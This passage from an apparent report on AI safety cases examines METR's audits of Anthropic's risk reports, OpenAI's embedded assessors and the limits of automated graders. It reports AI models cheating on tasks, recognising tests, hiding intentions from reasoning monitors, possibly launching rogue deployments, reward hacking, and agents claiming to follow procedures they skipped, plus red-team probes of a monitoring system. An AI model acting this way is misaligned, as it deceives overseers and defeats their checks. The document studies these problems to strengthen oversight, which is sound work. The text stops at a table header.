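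No experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do and that such evidence would be difficult to produce, though most practitioners consider them effective. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that use safety cases differ from others in many ways. A single review of one AI safety case, without a comparison group, adds little evidence.

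Feakins and colleagues argue instead that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design. They list the hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers have mostly written about justifying the release of a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

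On this view, an AI developer's safety case should cover decisions such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. If training made a model less likely to help with weapons but more inclined to flatter its users, a named person would have to accept that side effect. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of the safety case and repeats, intentionally or not, an old argument among safety engineers. They say a proper safety case already does what he wants, because its authors collect evidence about risks throughout development.

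This is only a partial answer to Greenblatt. The companies that worked on the Nimrod belonged to the tradition that Feakins and colleagues recommend, and still produced paper safety. Evidence from every stage of development gives reviewers more to check, but it also gives authors more documentation to complete. The paper's worked example in GSN covers deception by a model and help with weapons, and its evidence consists of references to existing research. The example shows what such a case would look like, but it did not test whether the method finds dangers that other methods miss.

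Some in the industry have since supported writing the case during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become full safety cases, but doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents in which models misbehaved.

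By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Starting at the training stage partly addresses the complaint that AI safety cases come too late.

The guidelines could easily become a checklist. A developer might show that it had used every recommended safeguard and still not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Buhl and colleagues would not count that as a safety case. The people who write the document will also usually want the training run to continue, so Greenblatt's worry applies to them. If OpenAI published how often its reviewers had stopped a run or rejected an argument, and why, outsiders could begin to judge whether an approval meant anything.

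## Outside auditors: access, independence and results

The people who write and approve a developer's safety documents usually want the model to go ahead, but an outside auditor may not. The auditor can test a claim only if the developer hands over the evidence, and the test helps the public only if the auditor can reach an unwelcome verdict without suffering for it and is free to publish it. Even when a developer formally grants all of this, the audit can still end up checking only form. The fullest record of such audits comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

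### Access, independence and freedom to publish

In the invented example of the release report on biological risk, an auditor with real access could open the session logs, see that the experts had tested an earlier version of the model, and rescore the raw answers. A developer could instead offer access that sounds generous but includes neither the logs nor the raw answers, such as a briefing, an unredacted copy of the report and a login for the finished model. The auditor could then truthfully claim to have seen non-public material without knowing which version the experts had tested.

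Outside evaluators can also get access too late. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that such late testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

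An auditor can be legally separate from a company and still not be independent of it. The audit firms in Gujarat were separate from the plants they inspected, but they needed the plants to hire them again the following year. An AI auditor that refuses fees can still depend on a developer if it needs the developer's models and data for its own research. Auditors and developers may also be friends, which a contract can't change.

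A developer might promise an auditor the final say over its conclusions but keep the right to remove the evidence from the published report, so readers can't check the conclusions for themselves. A right to veto publication can affect the report even if the developer never uses it, because an auditor who wants to publish has a reason to soften its criticism.

An audit can fail if it lacks access, independence or the freedom to publish its results. AI Lab Watch was free to publish and independent of the developers, but it never saw their logs. A consultant bound to secrecy might see every log and greatly improve the developer's work, but the public would be no better informed.

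### October 2025: an answer that changed

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received the unredacted text, an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, and sample data from earlier tests of model behaviour. The team could also question Anthropic's researchers in a shared chat channel.

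METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of ten main assumptions on which METR expected its verdict to depend. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors its reasoning.

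Anthropic at first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's staff later wrote that their questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication.

METR found the mistake because it asked Anthropic how it knew. A reviewer who only filed the completed checklist would have accepted the wrong answer. The answer seems to have been sincere, so the threat of a fine for lying would not have prevented it.

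METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although these estimates helped to show that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

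An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR called an issue significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim but did not affect the report's main conclusion. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but the drop in the count is only a rough measure of how much the report improved. Some of the remaining 12 issues were new, and the two organisations had dealt with others in conversation or correspondence.

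One of the three remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without ever writing that it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in those tests would be less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

### March 2026: evidence from both sides

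METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a similar document about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR had its own test results. While measuring the length of tasks the model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It had not used identical methods for the two models, however. METR also knew of other minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

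METR also asked Anthropic for information on more than two dozen points, and some of the answers raised new doubts. For example, Anthropic had tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered flaws in the report's other experiments.

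Anthropic had also scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic check of those environments by hand. This reassured METR considerably, but a reader told only that the company had run a scan would have had no reason to ask about the 4%.

The review also covered the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR had the original text, so unlike readers of the public version, it could check whether each redaction was there for the stated reason. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It considered all five redactions reasonable overall, but thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

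METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible evidence for a reviewer to use in March, but the people who decided on the release did not have it.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions. Without the earlier review, readers would see only the faults that remained, and might think the first version was better than it was.

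### May 2026: a survey with a missing answer

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

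Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

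METR, a careful reviewer, had repeated the mistake in March. Working from the published account of the same survey, it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic described the follow-up in correspondence, and it corrected the mistake once it had this information, which was closer to the original responses.

The missing answer makes little difference to the result, since 15 of the 16 ended up saying no. The answer options are a more serious problem. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked it. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but the responses could not distinguish a very low chance from a moderate one.

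A reviewer who checked only form would have found little wrong with the section.

| What Anthropic reported | A form check | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| A staff survey supports the main claim | Pass, because the report cites evidence | The wording may have encouraged low answers, and the lowest option covered everything below 50% |
| No participant thought the model met the threshold | Pass, because the report gives a result | Eleven said no at first, four said no after a follow-up, and one never answered |
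| The company followed up with some participants | Pass, because there was a quality check | The company contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk |
| The model can't fully automate AI research, so the risk is low | Pass, because the conclusion comes with a reason | AI could speed up research dramatically before it automates all of it |

METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. METR could report both judgments because it separately graded the reasoning, the information and its agreement with each claim.

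Anthropic agreed to correct the sentence about the survey, and METR dropped that issue from an updated version of its review. The correction made the report accurate on this point but did not make the survey more informative, and METR's main objections to the survey appear in both versions of the review.

### What METR took on trust

When the first review came out, METR's staff acknowledged that they had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. They wrote that their methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. They also distinguished this work, in which the developer makes the argument and METR criticises it, from an assessment in which the outsider builds the case from the beginning. The later reviews had similar limits. In May, METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees to change their answers, but it had only summaries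 of those conversations.

Some tests depend less on what the company says. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* also lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses. An outsider who gets past the monitoring shows that it is not secure, even if the company sincerely believes it is.

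METR tried a more independent kind of assessment in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers' internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The finding is unflattering to the companies, so it is some evidence that METR did not soften its conclusions in exchange for access.

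But the project was a pilot, and companies had the right to withdraw. A company that expects bad findings has the strongest reason to leave, so those that stay may not be typical. The auditor also has a reason to keep companies content, because they can leave.

### Closer access and heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require them to redact sensitive information.

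This changed METR's right to publish. In March and May, Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews entirely, although METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The old terms still applied to a short review that METR published five days after the announcement, so Anthropic could have blocked that one too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report.

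| Published | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and one employee interview | Review the text for confidential information | Made no changes |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and private answers to many questions | Redact or veto | Had one minor issue reworded |
| May 2026 | The survey questions and summaries of the follow-up | Redact or veto | Made no redactions |
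| 20 October 2026 | The internal report | Redact or veto | Made no redactions |
| 5 November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact, but not hide that it had done so | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of AI research |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Early warnings are most useful while the danger is still low, so a dispute about the threshold can matter even when both sides agree about the present risk.

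METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

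The difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI had sped up its research shows why the private evidence matters. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

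Since 1.97 is less than 2, a reviewer who compared the public sentence with that indicator would have found them consistent. Someone who read only the sentence could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR needed access to discover the difference and permission to publish it.

The redactions make METR's work harder to check, so readers have to trust the auditor as they previously had to trust the developer. In 2025, METR thought that the information removed from Anthropic's report would have added little to public understanding. In the November assessment, however, the missing material was much of the basis for the verdict. METR wrote that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic may have good reasons for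 its secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous.

### Whether METR is independent enough

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need any one developer's money to operate. But it accepts free model access and computing credits (tokens) from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

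Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no power over the company that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

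METR's published work partly answers the complaint that it is too close to Anthropic. METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, pointed out a miscounted survey answer and disagreed about an early warning. A captured auditor would probably have been less critical. However, METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk in the February, August and earlier reports it examined on sabotage and automated research. Those verdicts may well have been right, but they mean nobody has seen what either organisation would do if METR decided a model was too dangerous to use.

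Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank supervisor has the authority of a government, whereas METR is in the building because Anthropic invited it. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, and the embarrassment might hurt the company, but METR could not force Anthropic to let it back in.

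Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires the company's evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and rules out those who hold Anthropic equity or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criteria easily. Its operational independence is more debatable, because it studies the most advanced models and would lose access to much of what it studies if the developers withdrew their permission.

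### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They will publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The company's rules also cover disputes, conversations with employees and conflicts of interest.

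Each organisation works on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control, including whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the way it is scored.

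Transluce's project examines the tests themselves rather than a report based on them, which addresses a weakness common to the METR reviews. If OpenAI's tests miss most deception, a good score is little evidence that a model isn't deceptive, even if OpenAI reports the score accurately.

Critics have concentrated on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable, and nobody forced OpenAI to act.

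A fixed scope lets the developer influence which questions outsiders ask. Transluce could do excellent work on alignment evaluations while a more serious problem went unnoticed in a part of the company that no assessor had agreed to examine. Even with broad access, six people at a large company can look at only a small part of what they are allowed to see. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

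OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This gives readers some protection against access in name only. If OpenAI refused a request for training records, Apollo could say so, and readers would know that its verdict did not cover those records. Apollo's four months will run into 2027, so it is too early to judge the arrangement by its results.

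### Required and promised audits

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. SB 315, an Illinois law signed in July 2026, will change that. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, which gives developers and auditors time to prepare but means the law requires none in 2027.

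A yearly audit requirement would prevent a developer from escaping scrutiny by withdrawing an auditor's invitation, but it would not by itself make the audits more thorough. Gujarat's yearly audits were also compulsory, and auditors still filed false readings. An Illinois auditor could satisfy a developer by confirming that the company has a framework and keeps records under it, or could ask for the raw results and try to reproduce them. The second kind of audit would cost more and cause more disputes, so a developer that chose its own auditor would have a reason to prefer the first.

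In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic explains. They have an earlier deadline, 31 December, to hire one. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling this commitment, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible.

One critic objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. The critic sells audits and might gain from a stricter definition, particularly one that favoured established firms, which is a reason to be wary of any definition the critic proposes. But anyone can check the objection itself against the accord's text without relying on the critic's honesty.

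A company could easily exploit this gap by hiring a consultancy in the last week of December, paying it by the year, showing it only three finished documents and keeping control of what the consultancy publishes. Someone checking the pledge in January would find a signed contract with an outside firm and record that the company had complied. They would record the same result for a company that had let a hostile expert search its training logs for months.

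A strict definition of independence would have drawbacks too. Few people can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one, and many of them have worked for a developer, with one, or in the same building. If the accord had excluded everyone with such ties, companies might have been left with impartial auditors who couldn't follow the evidence. Disclosing ties and funding is a weaker remedy, but it lets readers decide how much to discount a favourable verdict. Gyges could make the case against METR partly because METR had published the awkward facts.

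### Assurance levels

People currently use "audit" for both the December consultancy and the months of work in the training logs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can justify.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers in general.
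- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to the whole organisation as well as its models. They propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** reduces the auditor's reliance on trust further.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Like AAL-3, it is not yet feasible.

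METR's first review belongs at the lowest level, since METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith. Employee-like access could support an audit at AAL-2, provided the auditors use it to check the company's statements against original records and not just to read the same reports in the company's office.

The levels describe the audit rather than the model's safety. Auditors could conclude from a thorough AAL-2 audit that a model is dangerous, and a model that passes at AAL-1 could be safe. A company could still advertise a high level as if it were a safety rating, so readers would need to know who assigned the level and on what evidence.

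The scale also measures what the auditor can establish, which may be much more than readers can check. METR had far better access in November than in 2025, so its verdict probably deserves more confidence. But a reader who distrusts METR would find fewer of its reasons in the published assessment, and a higher assurance level would not supply the missing ones.

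## Automated graders

A regulator or a conference may have hundreds of documents for each human reviewer, so software is an obvious way to read the ones reviewers can't get to. Developers already use automated graders to score their models' answers, and the same programs can score a risk report in seconds. But a grader that has only the report can't ask the experts who tested the model which version they used.

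### How a language model applies a rubric

A person or another model writes a list of criteria and gives each one points. A program then sends the grading model the document, one criterion and an instruction to decide whether the document satisfies it. The model returns a verdict, often with a short reason or a quoted passage. The program repeats this for every criterion and adds up the points.

Suppose a rubric for the release report on biological risk has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine of the points are for including something, such as the experts' qualifications or a threshold, and the tenth is for reaching the right conclusion. A report with all nine parts and a false conclusion scores at least 9 out of 10.

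An automated grader can check whether a report includes a risk assessment by reading the text. To check whether the assessment is right, it would need the session logs, the raw answers or a new test. With only the report, it can catch some errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a statement that contradicts well-known biology, but otherwise it can only judge whether the assessment reads like a correct one.

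A rule from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this limit exact:

I(fact; verdict) ≤ I(fact; text)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The rule means a verdict based only on a text can't contain more information about a fact than the text does. If the developer would have written the same six pages whichever version the experts tested, the right-hand side is zero. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, and a more capable grader would not raise it.

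The wording of the rubric also matters. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that allows 30 days to return electronics. A grader asked whether an answer is "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises 60 days. The paper compares six methods of producing rubrics, and none was best on every measure of quality. Rewriting rubrics to make them harder to exploit reduced the rate at which deliberately flawed answers got high scores from 46.4% to 36.0%.

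Rubric writers have a reason to prefer criteria about form, because graders easily agree on them and agreement is the usual test of a grader. Agreement on quality is much harder, even among people. In *SoK*, a review of how people and software grade law exams, Nagl (2026) cites a study in which 15 or 16 markers each graded the same 15 German scripts without a points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 18. Three programs checking for a heading would agree almost perfectly, but graders can also agree on a mistaken reading, as Roy and colleagues point out.

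Some systems require the grader to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion. Software can then confirm that the passage exists, and a person can find it quickly. Nagl cautions that a quotation doesn't show that the criterion is met, and in the example, the grader could quote the sentence on page 46 perfectly.

### Verdicts predictable from the rubric alone

A grader's verdict should depend on the answer it is grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two public sets of questions, one about health and one about research, in which every question has its own criteria. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded answers from several other models, marking each criterion pass or fail. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict those verdicts from the wording of the criterion, without showing it the question or the answer.

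The program did better than chance on both sets, scoring above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, after the researchers adjusted for the unequal numbers of passes and fails.

Differences in difficulty between criteria could explain this result. Even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable, because an answer is more likely to fail on "gives the correct initial dose" than on "is polite", for instance. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they have not established that the wording of the rubric causes the verdicts.

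They therefore ran a second test, with more worrying results. For each of 500 medical conversations, they picked one criterion and had another model write two answers, one meant to satisfy it and one to violate it. In the 493 usable pairs, the grader changed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7%. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

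The 37.7% limits how strongly a pass from this grader indicates a good answer, because the gap between its pass rates for good and bad answers can't be more than 37.7 percentage points. If it passed 80% of the good answers, it must have passed at least 42.3% of the bad ones, for a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9. That maximum is above the tick-box reviewer's 1.03 but far below the 4.5 of the reviewer who rescored the answers.

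Some of the failures may not be grading errors, because a few of the "violating" answers may have satisfied an ambiguous criterion. The grader was also a small, old model. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one grader, so their experiment can't rule it out. Current frontier models may well do much better. Anyone who relies on one could check by running the same paired test on it, which would cost very little.

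### Promises to follow a procedure

Safety documents often describe a procedure, such as reading every transcript of a test. If an AI agent does the reading and then writes the description, the grader has the agent's own account of its work. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared such accounts with logs of what the models did. He defines the gap as

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees to the procedure − share in which the log shows that it followed it

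In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files by opening each one, although they also had a tool that could process the files in a batch. With the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time, a gap of 100 percentage points between agreement and compliance.

Compliance depended heavily on the task. These averages for the same six models come from a larger set of experiments:

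| Instruction | Sessions in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Write down a reason for every decision | 97% |

The models nearly always followed the instruction to write down reasons, which produces text that a reader can see. They nearly always skipped the masking step, even without a batch tool that might have encouraged them to skip it. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed, helpful text regardless of how the model produced it. The pattern fits that explanation, but he did not vary how these models were trained, so other explanations remain possible. Whatever the cause, a full set of written reasons gives a reviewer little evidence of whether the model carried out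 the other steps.

The fault was easier to correct than the study's title suggests. When Shin explicitly told the models not to read in batches, average compliance rose to about 66%, though it ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for two other models. Removing the batch tool raised the average to about 75%, and a single correction during the session worked in all 30 cases. All six models are also well behind current ones.

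Shin then tested whether anyone could detect the gap from the text. Nine non-experts read the models' written output from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. In 15 of those sessions, the model had followed the procedure and given an honest account of its work, but the majority verdict was wrong about all 15. In preliminary results, language models acting as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. Guessing among the three categories would give about 33%. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

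He concludes from the data processing inequality that no reader, human or machine, can reliably recover the gap from text. But the inequality shows only that a reader can't learn more about the gap than the text contains. That amount need not be zero, and the language models' scores suggest that these texts contained a little. Regardless of the theorem, a developer whose agent reports reading 400 transcripts should keep a log of the files the agent opened and give it to the reviewer with the report.

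### Graders that check the result

Some graders check the result of a task instead of relying on a written account of it. If the task is to fix a program, the grader can run the program against a set of tests. If the task is to change an airline booking, the grader can compare the final state of the bookings database with the correct state. A confident summary doesn't raise the score if the tests fail or the booking is wrong.

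These graders can still pass empty work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined widely used tests of AI agents. One of them, τ-bench, includes requests from airline customers that the airline's rules forbid. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the one it started with. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks.

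The database was real evidence and the grader read it correctly, but on the forbidden requests, an unchanged database is equally likely whether the agent has understood the rules or crashed. The designers could have found the problem by running a do-nothing agent before publishing any scores, and they could fix it by also requiring agents to tell the customer why they can't help. Zhu and colleagues found a related weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where some tasks had too few tests to show that a repair was correct.

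The same weakness is more dangerous when a low score is reassuring. In a test of whether a model can break into computers, a model that does nothing scores zero, and so does one whose tools failed to load. A grader that only counts successful break-ins would record both as evidence of safety. The scoring program in the invented biology example made this kind of mistake when it gave zero to correct answers in the wrong format. OpenAI guarded against one version of this mistake by counting GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes. A reviewer can guard against others by asking for evidence that the model could complete an easier task with the same tools.

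### From checklists to research judgement

Scientific conferences were early to try automated review, and they began with form. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist that covers, for example, whether they have reported their methods in enough detail. In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with the paper before submission, and reported the results in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*.

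Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a follow-up survey, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). The researchers also found that authors could get better scores by inventing justifications, as one would expect with a grader that relies only on what authors tell it. Although the assistant helped authors who wanted to improve their papers, it would have been bad at judging those who only wanted to pass.

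Later projects have given models harder tasks. At the ICLR conference in 2025, a model commented on thousands of randomly chosen reviews, pointing out faults such as vague criticism, but people still made every decision. Thakkar and colleagues report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on substance, using 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. A model has to judge whether the method in each proposal is sound before anyone has spent time and computing power on it. The answer key comes from human reviewers' soundness scores, so a model would lose marks for spotting a flaw the reviewers had missed.

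In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a similar test on AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which two proposals differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

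The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most of the other models were close to the 50% expected by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers.

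With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Random guessing could plausibly score 40% or 60%, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to dismiss, but the 77% is also an estimate, and it applies to pairs chosen because the researchers had clear preferences. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

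A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. The test also measures only agreement with experts' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

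These results still matter for safety documents, where a reviewer often has to judge whether a test was worth doing. In the biology example, the reviewer has to decide whether 40 written tasks are a good way to learn what a novice could do at a bench. That is closer to the judgement in *TASTE* than to looking for a heading. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models concentrate too much on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. The same habit could lead a model to overrate an assessment because it answers every question in a framework.

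### Grading a record during training

A poor grader does more damage in training than in review. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score determines which behaviour the model repeats, so thousands of rounds of training can push the model towards whatever the grader mistakenly rewards. By Goodhart's law, both the score and the record then become less reliable as measures of compliance.

Google published an example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

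| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
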